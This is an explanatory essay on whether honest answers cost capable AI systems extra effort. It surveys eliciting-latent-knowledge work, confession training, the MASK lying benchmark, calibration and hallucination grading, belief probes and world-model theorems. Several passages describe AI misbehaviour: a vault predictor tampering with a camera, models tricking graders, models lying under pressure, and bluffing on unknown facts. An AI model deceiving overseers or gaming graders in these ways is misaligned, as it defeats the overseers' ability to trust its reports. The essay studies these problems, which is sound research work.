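# Whether honest answers cost a capable AI system anything

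## The claim that honesty is nearly free and the premises it needs

In AI safety research, a system counts as honest if its answers state what it believes. Some researchers expect honesty to take a capable system little extra effort. They reason that the system must already work out what is going on around it to act well, so an honest answer only has to repeat the result.

A car's navigation system is a simple example. Suppose it receives notice that a bridge on the usual route has closed, and it directs the driver to the next crossing. If the driver then asks whether the bridge is open, the system needs to do very little more to answer. It has already used the closure data to plan the route, so it only has to put that data into a short sentence. A false answer would, if anything, take more work, because somebody would have to write code to make it up.

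It is harder to say whether the same holds for a large neural network. The network learns what it knows during training, not from closures that someone types into a table, and it stores that knowledge in a form its developers mostly cannot read. The people who question it may also be asking about things they cannot check.

### The terms

A *world model* is whatever inside a system lets it predict how its environment behaves and responds to actions. In the navigation system, it is the map with its closures. In a neural network, it may be a pattern spread across billions of parameters. A system's *belief* about a question is what its world model implies about the answer, given what the system has observed. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, represent a system's beliefs as a causal model, a set of variables with arrows showing which influence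 which. The term "belief" is still hard to apply in some cases. Evans, in *Truthful and honest AI*, a call for research proposals, asks whether the language model GPT-3 knows that the right answer to a question is yes if it can predict that a scientist would answer yes and a layperson no.

An *honest answer* states what the system believes. A *truthful answer* is true, whatever the system believes. Evans illustrates the difference with a system that believes the Earth is flat. If it says so, it is honest but wrong. If it says the Earth is round to do better on a science quiz, it is truthful but dishonest. The claim that honesty is nearly free is about honesty in this sense, in systems that are also what Evans calls candid, meaning willing to answer. Without candor, a system could easily avoid lying by never answering, but it would not help anyone.

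The *overseer* is the person or process that asks the system questions and judges its answers. Many of the questions worth asking are about *latent variables*, facts about the world that the overseer cannot observe directly. Friedl and colleagues give the example of an AI weather reporter that receives measurements such as temperature, rainfall and wind speed, but not sunshine. Sunshine affects the other measurements, so the system can guess how sunny it was, but the developers have no record to check the guess against. In another of their examples, a drone streams its camera images and LiDAR readings (distances measured by laser) to a human. The human cannot interpret the LiDAR readings, while the drone uses them to judge the shape and distance of the objects around it. The drone can therefore know more than the person questioning it, even though both have the same data.

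The *reporter* is the component, built in or added, that turns a system's internal state into answers. In the car, it is the few lines of code that turn a map entry into a sentence. The *marginal cost of honesty* is whatever honest reporting requires beyond what the system already needs for its task. The claim is that this cost is close to zero.

### Where the claim comes from

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, set out the claim in 2021 in a post about what he called a naive training strategy. Suppose a developer trains one system both to make money and to answer questions about what is happening in the world. The developer trains it on questions that people can answer reliably and hopes it will also answer honestly when people don't know the answer. If the system buys a stock because it expects a merger, it should say that it expects a merger. If it expects the merger because it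 has inferred that the executives have been in talks for a month, it should mention the talks. Christiano wanted whatever the system knew and used for trading to be just as available for answering questions, but he was not asking it to justify its trades.

On the hopeful view, training could produce an honest system because answering honestly to the best of one's ability is a natural thing to learn. There may be a simple way to translate the system's world model into ordinary language, and if so the learning algorithm could find it. Christiano did not vouch for this view, and had mostly avoided the strategy because he feared that a system would instead learn to game its training, for instance by predicting how people would answer. He took it up partly because he had the impression that a large share of the optimists among machine-learning researchers expected something like it to work.

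Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) made the same idea more concrete that December in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI system guarding a diamond in a vault full of sensors and actuators. One part of it, the predictor, takes recent camera footage and a proposed series of actions and forecasts what the camera will show next. Some of these plans are too complicated for a person to follow, and one might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, so that the forecast still shows a safe diamond. They argue that the predictor must in some sense have registered the tampering, since otherwise it could not have predicted what the tampered camera would show. They find it plausible at first sight that a reporter trained to answer questions in easy cases would also be honest in hard ones. The predictor "already has to build up an understanding of the situation", and the most natural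 way to answer may be to put that understanding into words. They then spend much of the report looking for ways this could fail.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a later version of the claim, based on work at OpenAI. In that work, a model does a task and then writes a second output, the confession, which is rewarded only for honesty about how the task went. The hypothesis is that honesty is "the path of least resistance" because telling the truth is easier than constructing an elaborate lie. Suppose that on a hard programming problem, an attempt at a real solution has a 10 percent chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50 percent chance of fooling the grader. The trick then has the higher expected reward. In the confession, a lie might again fool the grader half the time, but the model can instead show how the trick worked. Admitting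 the trick has the higher expected reward as long as the grader verifies such admissions more than half the time, and the model keeps whatever reward the trick earned. This version covers only the system's own conduct, and it relies more on incentives than on what the system has already worked out. It still shares the main idea that the system already has the material for an honest answer but would have to invent the material for a lie.

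### Why a cheap form of honesty would matter

The alternatives look difficult. Developers building a system that pursues what people want would need some account of what people want, and would have to judge the system's behaviour in situations that nobody can evaluate. Asking whether the diamond is still in the room takes no theory of human values. Christiano and colleagues stress that people understand perfectly well what it means for a camera to show something other than what is happening. An overseer who asked and got an honest no could reject the plan without understanding how the tampering worked.

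Evans also sees a use for honesty during training. When an action's consequences are too difficult or too slow for people to assess, developers could build the system's own assessment into the reward, which only helps if that assessment is honest. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) is about truthfulness rather than honesty, but it gives a similar reason for starting there. It calls truthfulness "a clearer and narrower objective than alignment" and suggests that developers with a powerful truthful system could ask it which actions are aligned.

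If current AI systems lose almost nothing by being honest, developers also have less reason to build a new kind of system. Yoshua Bengio proposes a new kind in an interview with Robert Wiblin. He would train systems from the start on what is probably true, by having them assign probabilities to statements in ordinary language, whereas current systems learn what a human would say next.

### Five things that "cost" can mean

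An honest reporter can add little to a system by one measure and a lot by another. The simplest measure is size, meaning the extra parameters the reporter takes up or, in the more abstract version theorists use, the extra bits needed to describe the system. *Teaching ML to Answer Questions Honestly* (Christiano, 2021) illustrates this with invented figures, in which the world model takes a trillion bits, a component that answers honestly takes 10,000, and a component that predicts what a human would answer takes 1,000. The honest component is then one hundred-millionth the size of the world model but ten times the size of its rival. For a training process that favours short descriptions, the second comparison is the one that matters, because both components need the world model and its size cancels out.

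A procedure with a short description can still take a long time to run, so the computation needed for each answer has to be considered separately. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor that stores what is at every position in space. A person thinks in coarser terms, such as "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack". To say where the diamond is, the reporter searches the positions until it finds the diamond, then checks which human description fits. These instructions might fit in a line or two, but carrying them out could take as many steps as there are positions.

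Training also needs supervision, meaning feedback from somebody who can tell a good answer from a bad one. The developers of the weather reporter can check its answers about temperature against the reports, but they cannot make its reward depend directly on sunshine, because they do not observe sunshine. Better instruments sometimes help. Friedl and colleagues recall that astronomers inferred Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. If developers need better instruments to label answers, obtaining those instruments is part of the work of training for honesty. Christiano and colleagues limit how much such work can add. They want a *competitive* method, meaning one that uses only a small amount more computation than training the same kind of system with no regard to honesty.

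Honesty might also make a system worse at its job. For example, a navigation system might honestly answer every question about its map but plan slower routes. Evans asks for techniques that make models more honest without lowering their scores on standard benchmarks.

Finally, honesty can hinder whatever the system is trying to bring about. Evans mentions selling a product and brokering a deal as objectives that could put pressure on truthfulness. For example, a sales assistant that admits the cheaper model would do just as well loses the bigger sale. An honest answer could set back a system's aims without lowering any benchmark score, because developers choose the benchmarks but may not have chosen, or even know, everything the system has come to pursue.

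### The argument in six premises

Written out in full, the case for nearly free honesty has six premises.

1. Competence requires an accurate world model.
2. That world model contains the answers to the overseer's questions.
3. The part of the system that speaks can reach those contents.
4. Training selects a reporter that reads them out.
5. Translation into human concepts stays cheap as the system improves.
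6. Reporting costs the system nothing that it is pursuing.

If all six premises hold, the marginal cost of honesty is close to zero and stays there as systems become more capable. The argument applies to each question separately. All six premises might hold for a question about a closed bridge while one fails for a question about the system's own plans. A single counterexample therefore excludes only the questions where a premise fails, and the claim still covers the rest.

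The argument for premise 1 is that a system needs accurate information to succeed. A navigation system with an old map sends drivers to a closed bridge, so one that keeps getting them home presumably has the closure right. The reasoning about the vault's predictor is similar. Premise 2 is a further claim, because a model can be accurate about everything it covers and still not cover what somebody asks about. The navigation system's map needs to include the closure but doesn't need to include the reason for it, which the driver may well want to know.

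Premise 3 requires the part of the system that answers questions to have access to the relevant information. The voice in the dashboard might come from a different supplier than the route planner and have no connection to the closure data, in which case the car has the information about the bridge but cannot report it. Barak and colleagues think their own set-up provides good access. The model that writes the confession has the same weights as the model that did the task, and it can draw on the internal activations from that work, including reasoning it never put into words.

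A reporter with access to the whole world model could translate the system's beliefs into human terms, or it could state what a person would conclude from the visible evidence. Both methods give the same answers wherever people judge correctly. Premise 4 is that training produces a reporter that translates. If ordinary training did not, developers would have to buy extra labels, which is where the cost of supervision comes in.

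Premise 5 holds only if an AI system's probabilities can be converted into human terms by a procedure that stays short to describe and quick to run, however far the system's concepts drift from human ones. In *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, a follow-up to his earlier posts, Christiano treats the meaning of questions as a function, Answer(*q*, *p*), which takes a question *q* and a probability distribution *p* over states of the world and returns an answer. For "Is there a cat in the room?" the answer might be that there was one until recently but it has probably just left. The function is simple, but it requires probabilities over states in the *human's* world model. An AI system's probabilities may range over something quite different, in which case they must be converted before the function can apply. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the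 2021 report on the vault, named the mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the report's core difficulty.

Premise 6 is about motive. An ordinary navigation system gains nothing from a driver's ignorance of the roads. But suppose its maker collects a fee for every car that takes the toll tunnel and trains the system to bring in those fees. If the free bridge reopens and the driver asks about it, the honest answer loses the system a fee.

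## The cost of a sincere answer and the cost of a correct one

In an example from Friedl and colleagues, a football referee has to rule on an offside he did not see, so he relies on the linesmen. They are right 99 percent of the time, but this time they wrongly report offside and he repeats it. His call is honest because it matches what he thinks, but it isn't true. Being honest took him almost no effort because he had already made up his mind, but he would have needed a better view of the pitch to be right.

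The claim that honesty is nearly free is strongest when it covers only sincerity of this kind. Take a question about a variable Y, such as whether the striker was offside, and let *o* stand for everything the system has observed. The answer *y* is honest, in the formal definition that Friedl and colleagues give, if no other value is more probable under the system's own model:

Pr(Y = *y* | *o*) ≥ Pr(Y = *y′* | *o*) for every possible value *y′*.

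An answer that Y equals *y* is truthful if Y really equals *y*, but honesty only requires the system to find the most probable value in its own model and state it. A system can therefore be honest however little it knows. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the system and its questioners describe the world with the same variables, so the system does not have to translate its answer.

Their definition treats every question as a request for a best guess. They acknowledge that a questioner may want something else, for example to know how confident the system is, and say the definition would then have to change. The choice matters when even the best guess is very probably wrong.

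### When honest answers are also true

A referee can also be honestly wrong with all the evidence in front of him. Friedl and colleagues describe one who believes his linesmen have taken bribes, although they never make a mistake. A striker scores from an onside position, the linesmen report it correctly, and the referee disallows the goal because he does not trust them. Better linesmen would not help him, because the error comes from his model of the situation.

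Theorem 4.1 gives conditions under which neither problem arises. The system must be "in a position to correctly guess" Y, meaning that whatever it observes, one value of Y is objectively the most likely and that value is almost always the true one. The referee with the 99 percent linesmen fails this condition. The system must also be capable enough. A fully capable system chooses the best policy under every possible change to its environment. For example, if a weather station's wind gauge jams and shows "no wind", a fully capable weather reporter that learns of the fault stops trusting the gauge and uses its other measurements.

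The proof relies on an earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, which shows that a system's model of its environment comes arbitrarily close to the true model as the system approaches full capability. When the evidence settles the question, the true model gives the correct value a probability of 1, so a system whose model is close enough to the true one gives that value a probability above one half. No other value can then be more probable, so the system's best guess is always right, and its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones.

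The result holds for almost all environments in which the system makes a single decision, that decision affects nothing except the system's own reward, and the best decision depends on what the world is like. Even in these environments, getting correct answers requires somebody to supply observations good enough to settle the question and to train the system past the threshold, and both can be expensive.

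Developers can still encourage honesty in systems that make mistakes. Suppose an infallible video review checks every call after a match, and the referee earns a bonus for each correct one. He does best by making the call he thinks is most likely to be right, so rewarding correct calls also encourages honest ones. But Friedl and colleagues also prove that such a reward does not guarantee honest answers outside training.

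### What a scoring rule penalises

For many questions a probability is more useful than a best guess, and there the two costs separate neatly. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between a forecast and what happened, with 1 standing for "it happened" and 0 for "it did not". A lower score is better. Suppose a system believes that the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.7. If it reports 0.7, its error is 0.3 when it rains and 0.7 when it stays dry, so its expected loss is

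0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21.

If it claims to be certain of rain, it loses nothing when it rains and a full point when it doesn't, for an expected loss of 0.30. Excessive modesty costs something too: a report of 0.5 gives 0.25. In general, a system that believes *p* and reports *r* has an expected loss of

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)².

The second term is the penalty for insincerity, and the system can bring it to zero just by reporting its belief. The first term stays the same whatever the system says. To lower it, the system needs evidence that moves its belief closer to 0 or 1. If a radar reading will put the chance of rain at either 0.9 or 0.5, with equal probability, the expected loss falls from 0.21 to 0.17, the average of 0.09 and 0.25. The earlier improvement from 0.30 to 0.21 required only a sincere report, but this further improvement of 0.04 requires the radar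 reading.

Economists use the same idea to get people to reveal what they believe. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) describe a rule that pays a person 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if a statement turns out true and 1 − *x*² dollars if it turns out false, where *x* is the probability the person announced. Anyone who wants as much money as possible should announce their real belief. They point out that a language model cannot receive the money and might not care about it if it could. Friedl and colleagues add that a payment rule works on someone whose aims are already fixed, and only while somebody is paying, whereas developers want training to shape the system so that it stays honest later, when nobody is scoring its answers.

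### Saying "I don't know"

The system's expected loss is 0.21 if its belief is right. This will match its actual average loss only if the system is *calibrated*, meaning that about 70 percent of the things it gives a 70 percent chance turn out to be true. Calibration takes little knowledge. In a town where it rains on 30 percent of days, a forecaster who says "30 percent" every morning is calibrated without looking at the sky. Her average loss will never fall below 0.21 that way, but she isn't claiming to know more than she does.

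Language models may pick up some calibration during *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which they learn to predict large amounts of text. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that if a model's probabilities were systematically too high or too low, scaling them up or down would improve its predictions, so training tends to remove the error. They reproduce a chart in which GPT-4 is well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, and note that later reinforcement learning can make models less well calibrated.

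A system with a rough idea of its own confidence can often answer honestly with far less work than it would need to answer correctly. Kalai and colleagues give the example of asking a system to decrypt a message. Without the key, this may take more computation than any computer can perform, but the system can give the valid answer "I don't know" without attempting the decryption.

Computation doesn't help with some facts. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from general principles, so a model can know the date only if it saw it in its training data. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" shows that if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20 percent of birthday questions wrong. The paper adds that someone could easily build a system that never hallucinates by giving it a database of answers and a calculator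 and having it say "I don't know" to everything else.

Models often bluff when they don't know the answer. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in the autumn. Unless the model rated those three dates equally likely, at least one of them was not its best guess. Even its best guess would have been a poor answer, because the instruction was to respond only with knowledge of the date.

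Kalai and colleagues put much of the blame on grading. Most tests of language models award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a one-in-ten chance of guessing right would therefore average 0.1 points by guessing and none by saying "I don't know". They prove that under such grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining.

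An honest "I don't know" takes little computation but loses points on the tests that developers use to compare models. This makes it hard to meet Evans's request, in his call for proposals, that honesty techniques leave scores on standard benchmarks intact. On those nine benchmarks, a model that stops guessing when it doesn't know the answer will probably score lower, even if it knows as much as before.

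Kalai and colleagues propose changing the grading so that each question states a confidence threshold *t* and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. With a threshold of 0.5, a wrong answer loses one point, and a model that is 70 percent sure has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points if it answers. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, and the same model's expected score is 0.7 − 2.7 = −2 points. The model should answer in the first case and abstain in the second. In both cases, the honest response to the question as worded also has the highest expected score.

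### Holding AI to more than sincerity

If sincerity is so easy, a rule that demands only sincerity may be too weak. *Truthful AI* warns of *strategic delusion*. Suppose training rewards a sales system both for being honest and for telling customers that a product is safe. The system can satisfy both by coming to believe that the product is safe. The paper also compares a future network of AI systems to a company whose spokesperson sincerely repeats to the public a claim that her colleagues know is false. The company misleads the public even though nobody in it says anything they disbelieve.

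The paper therefore proposes to judge AI systems by whether their statements are true. Since no system can always be right, the standard would forbid only *negligent falsehoods*, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system at the time should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. An assessor would consider what information the system had and how well current AI understands the subject, but would not have to establish what the system believed or why it made the statement. The standard could become stricter as the technology improves.

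This standard is stricter than the one people normally apply to each other, but *Truthful AI* argues that applying it to machines would have fewer drawbacks. AI systems may be able to meet high standards more consistently than people can. The freedom to tell a white lie seems worth protecting for people but matters less for AI systems, and the public might accept harsh penalties for AI lies that would be excessive for human ones. Monitoring is also easier, because developers can record what a system says and automate much of the checking.

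All this makes enforcement easier, but a system still has to find out what is true before it can say so. The negligence rule limits how much checking that requires. It would not penalise a referee for an error that no referee in his position could have caught, but it would penalise one who ignored reliable linesmen, even if he sincerely distrusted them.

### Separating lies from mistakes

*Truthful AI* favors testing for truth over honesty, partly because it is hard to find out what an AI system believes. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tried to test for honesty anyway in *The MASK Benchmark*. They argued that most supposed tests of honesty measured knowledge, so a model that knew more facts looked more honest.

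The benchmark has about 1,500 examples, each built around a checkable proposition, such as one about the US poverty rate in 2020. The model first gets a *pressure prompt*, a realistic situation in which a false statement would be useful, such as writing a press statement or grant proposal. Separately, it gets the same question three times in neutral wording, plus two indirect questions if the proposition is yes-or-no. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains that one of the six kinds of pressure prompt has no neutral questions because the prompt already gives the model the facts. For the other five, if the neutral answers agree, Ren and colleagues treat them as the model's belief. They record a lie if the model's statement under pressure contradicts that belief, and a mistake if the belief itself is false. They do not count evasive answers as lies, or cases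 where the model shows no consistent belief.

| Model | Share of examples on which it lied |
|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 63.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.5% |
| GPT-4o | 44.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% |

Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to have more accurate beliefs, with a rank correlation of 0.87. They also tended to be less honest, with a correlation of −0.60 between training computation and honesty.

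In every case that counts as a lie, the model either gave the honest answer when asked neutrally or had the facts in its prompt, so it needed no extra evidence to be honest. This supports the idea that a sincere answer needs little beyond what the system already has, but it also shows that a system may still not give one. In a further test, models whose stated preferences placed more value on honest outcomes lied less often, which fits the idea that lying depends on what else a model is pursuing.

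The percentages are weak evidence about ordinary use. Scale Labs, which runs a public leaderboard for the benchmark, explains that people wrote the prompts adversarially against a list of existing models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In most categories, between 15 and 25 percent of the prompts include an outright request for a false statement, as do about half of the disinformation prompts. A model that complies may be following instructions too readily rather than trying to deceive the person it is talking to.

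Results from 2026 vary widely. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives honesty scores of around 45 percent for its own model and most of the comparison models, but 88.3 percent for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. *Lies We Can See* (2026) reran the public examples on twelve models that process both images and text, and GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini scored high. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), adjusting Llama-3.3-70B's internal activity while it wrote raised its score from 53.6 to as much as 81.2 percent. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises another study with the same design, in which larger and more capable models were again not reliably more honest. These results are consistent with Ren and colleagues' suspicion that high scores come from how developers design and fine-tune a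 model.

When the overseer cannot check the answer, a model that gave the same insincere answer with and without pressure would pass as honest, because the method treats the neutral answer as the model's belief. Ren and colleagues found some independent support for their labels by asking GPT-4o afterwards, in a prompt meant to remove the pressure, whether it had lied. Its replies agreed with the labels in 83.6 percent of cases, but this check also relies on the model answering honestly.

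### Whether there is a belief to report

Everything so far assumes that the system has beliefs. Some critics deny that language models believe anything, arguing that they only predict which words come next. If these critics are right, a language model has no beliefs to express sincerely, and it makes no sense to ask what sincerity costs it.

Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, and people came to track the truth about many things because it helped. A model trained to predict text might also track which sentences are true because that helps it predict. Whether it does is a question for experiment, and they propose four standards for an internal pattern that might count as a belief:

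- **Accuracy:** the pattern should mostly mark true statements as true on subjects where the model ought to know the answer.
- **Coherence:** it should respect logic and survive rewording, so that a model that accepts "Paris is in France" rejects "Paris is not in France".
- **Uniformity:** the same way of reading the pattern should work for cities, numbers and other subjects.
- **Use:** the model should rely on the pattern, so that if researchers alter it, the model's answers change to match.

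Earlier attempts did badly by these standards. Researchers trained *probes*, small programs that predict from a model's internal activity whether it treats a statement as true, and reached over 80 percent accuracy on common facts. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent. The probes had evidently detected something other than belief. Other researchers found that the pattern for truth differed between positive and negative statements about the same cities, which Herrmann and Levinstein consider weak evidence against uniformity.

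More recent evidence gives more support to the view that models have beliefs. *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) tested models against all four standards. Large models did well on accuracy, and their behaviour changed reliably when their activity was shifted along the directions the probes had found. Their coherence was moderate. Probes trained on varied data found directions for truth that held across subjects.

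Moderate coherence may be enough, because people's beliefs are not perfectly coherent either. A character in *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026), a comic dialogue about such research, remarks that the probabilities people give often break the rules of probability too. But some standards are still needed. Wilder points out in *Do LLMs have beliefs* that one can explain any behaviour by attributing sufficiently bizarre beliefs, so talk of belief is useful only if it is tied to some account of what a rational agent would believe.

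Herrmann and Levinstein treat belief as a matter of degree, which allows a narrower reply to the critics. The claim that sincerity takes little effort applies only where a model has a firm belief, and a model may have one about the capital of France but none about an obscure statistic. Ren and colleagues made the same distinction when they did not count an answer as a lie if the model's neutral answers disagreed, and they found that larger models answered consistently more often. When its answers disagree, a model can still be honest by saying that it has no settled view. To find that out, it may only need to answer a few rewordings of the question and compare the answers. Kalai and colleagues note that researchers already use such inconsistencies to detect hallucinations.

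## Whether competent agents must have accurate world models

The argument that honest answers take a capable system little extra work starts from the premise that competence requires an accurate world model. The premise is true by design for some systems. Developers train the vault's predictor to forecast what the camera will show, so it has to model the vault. The premise is less obvious for a system trained only to act, which might have learned habits that work without predicting anything.

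### The good regulator theorem

The best-known argument for the premise comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) wanted to show that anyone who builds a successful controller must, even unintentionally, build a model of the system it controls. They hoped this would also give brain science a theoretical basis, since a brain regulates its owner's survival.

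In their set-up, a regulator responds to the state S of some system with an action R, and the two together determine an outcome Z. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* uses the example of a thermostat, where S is the changing temperature outside. R is then the heating and Z the temperature of the room. Conant and Ashby call regulation successful when the outcome varies as little as possible, and they measure the variation by its entropy,

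H(Z) = −Σ p(*z*) log p(*z*),

which is zero if the outcome is always the same and grows as the outcomes spread out.

The proof is short. If the regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another in the same state, and the two lead to different outcomes, it could lower the entropy by taking the action whose outcome is already more common more often. So at minimum entropy, all the actions it uses in a given state must lead to the same outcome, and it can use just one of them without raising the entropy. The simplest optimal regulator therefore has exactly one action for each state. Conant and Ashby call this mapping from states to actions a model of the system.

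Most people mean more by a model than the good regulator theorem requires, which is that the regulator have one action for each state of the system. Suppose a wine cellar stays at 12 degrees in any weather as long as the door is shut. A regulator that keeps the door shut all year is optimal, because the temperature never varies. It satisfies the theorem because it has one action for each kind of weather, even though that action is always the same. But nobody could learn anything about the weather by studying it, and if an overseer asked it whether it was raining, it would have no belief to report. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) objects more generally that the mapping from states to actions can be a constant function. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth writes that the 1970 paper may have "the most misleading title and summary"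 he has seen in mathematics. He says its claim is false if making a model means reconstructing a system's variables and structure.

Conant and Ashby claim less in the body of "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System" than in its title. They acknowledge that some optimal regulators are not models, even in their weak sense of the word, and say only that these regulators are more complicated than necessary.

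### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Richens and his co-authors at Google DeepMind set out to prove a stronger claim. They were responding to Rodney Brooks, who proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can arise in agents that simply react to what they sense.

Their environment has a finite number of states. In each state the agent takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state with a fixed probability. P is the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. A world model, in their sense, is a set of estimates of all these probabilities with a known limit on the error. They assume the agent always sees which state it is in, has at least two actions, and can get from any state to any other.

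The agent receives goals and acts on them. A simple goal is to reach some state immediately, at the next step or eventually, and longer goals string these together. In one example from Richens and colleagues, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine, by carrying out a series of steps that all have to work, or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The *depth* of a goal, *n*, is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The agent also has a *failure rate*, δ: for every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best chance any agent could have. If the best possible robot would succeed 80 percent of the time and δ is 0.1, this one must succeed at least 72 percent of the time. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about how the agent was built or trained.

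The robot's choice between the repair and the engineer depends on how likely the repair is to work, so watching the choice reveals something about that likelihood. The proof makes this exact. Suppose a latch opens on 30 percent of attempts, and the robot's goal amounts to a bet on ten attempts. Before it touches the latch, the robot must choose to start with action A, and succeed if the latch opens at most *k* times, or with action B, and succeed if it opens more than *k* times.

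When *k* is 2, option A has a 38 percent chance and option B has 62 percent. When *k* is 3, the chances are 65 and 35 percent. The best agent therefore switches from B to A when *k* reaches 3, which matches the latch's 3 in 10 probability of opening. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 has to switch at the same point, because the wrong choice at either value of *k* would give it less than two-thirds of the best available chance. An observer can therefore work out how the latch behaves from the robot's first action alone. Doing the same for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole model.

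Each attempt adds two steps to the goal (return to the latch and turn it, then get the required result), and the opening action adds one more, so ten attempts make a goal of depth 21. Deeper goals allow more attempts and a finer estimate. If P̂ is the estimate, Theorem 1 guarantees that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If an agent has a failure rate of 0.1 on goals up to depth 101, which allow 50 attempts, the error bound for an outcome with a probability of 0.5 is √(0.5/90), or about 0.075. The estimate must therefore fall between 0.425 and 0.575.

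The error bound can be tight even for an agent that fails often, if its goals are deep enough. An agent whose success rate is a tenth of the best possible has δ = 0.9, but if it achieves that rate on goals of depth 901, the bound is again 0.075. In this setting, even an agent that mostly fails at very long tasks must have an accurate model if it has that relative success rate.

This answers Brooks for environments of this kind, but it relies on the strong assumption that the agent can always get back to where it was. In the vault, there may be no action that brings the diamond back once a thief has left with it, and a bet on 50 repeated attempts makes no sense there. Richens and colleagues expect more realistic environments to require more of an agent, but they have not proved it.

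### Rare events

The guarantee is much weaker for improbable outcomes. With a failure rate of 0.1, the bound works out as follows:

| True probability | Largest error, goals up to depth 101 | Largest error, goals up to depth 1,001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.024 |
| 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.014 |
| 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.0047 |
| 0.001 | 0.0047 | 0.0015 |

The errors shrink more slowly than the probabilities from row to row. For an outcome with a probability of 0.001, the bound at depth 101 is nearly five times the probability itself. The method returns an estimate of zero, which is well within that bound. In 50 attempts, such an outcome has a 95 percent chance of never happening, so the agent bets on "at most *k*" every time, just as it would if the outcome were impossible. The agent would need to handle goals of about depth 2,200 for the bound to fall to 0.001.

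Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent with imperfect success or goals of limited depth may not have to learn some rare transitions. It may still know about them, because the bound only limits how wrong the estimate can be.

Overseers often ask about rare events, because many accidents are rare. Suppose cleaning the vault's camera has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaving it pointed at the wrong shelf. By this standard, a system could guard the vault competently and still believe that cleaning the camera is perfectly safe. If asked, it would honestly say so.

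Tampering that the system could carry out itself is different, because P is the probability of an outcome *given* the action. A trick that fools the camera nine times out of ten has a P of 0.9 even if nobody has ever tried it. An agent that is competent at every goal of depth 101, including goals that call for the trick, must have a fairly accurate estimate of how often it works. But an agent that is competent only at the tasks its developers gave it need not have one if the trick never made a difference to those tasks.

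### The experiment

To test the method, Richens and colleagues generated random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on records of random moves that ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps, with ten agents for each length. They then used a simplified version of the method to estimate the outcome probabilities from each agent's choices alone.

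| Steps of experience | Average error, depth 10 | Average error, depth 50 | Average error, depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Experience made more difference to the estimates than depth did. The estimates hardly improved beyond depth 50, presumably because the method had already extracted nearly everything the agent had learned. All the agents failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's condition on the failure rate, but the average error still fell with depth at about the rate the theorem predicts. This is encouraging because real agents also do well on some tasks and fail completely on others.

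However, these agents were built with explicit world models. Each one estimated the transition probabilities from its record and then planned with them. The experiment therefore shows that the method can find a built-in model. It is not evidence that agents built without a model develop one anyway. The support for that claim comes from the proof.

### Agents with only immediate goals

The bound is uninformative at depth 1. Richens and colleagues show in Theorem 2 that a *myopic* agent, whose goals must all come true right after its first action, can be optimal without a world model. For these agents, the uninformative bound therefore reflects a fact about the agents rather than a weakness of the proof.

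A myopic agent, which pursues only immediate goals, only needs to know which action is best. If one lever opens a door 90 percent of the time and another 80 percent, it should pull the first, and it should do the same if the figures are 2 percent and 1 percent. In their proof, Richens and colleagues consider environments in which every action has the same effect. Any choice is then optimal for any immediate goal, whatever the probabilities are, so nobody can infer anything about them from the agent's choices.

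Suppose a system picks the next advertisement to show and earns a reward if the reader clicks. To choose perfectly, it only needs to know which advertisement is most likely to get a click. If an overseer asks how likely a click is, the system may have no accurate belief to report, even though it was trained only on clicks.

### Coping with change

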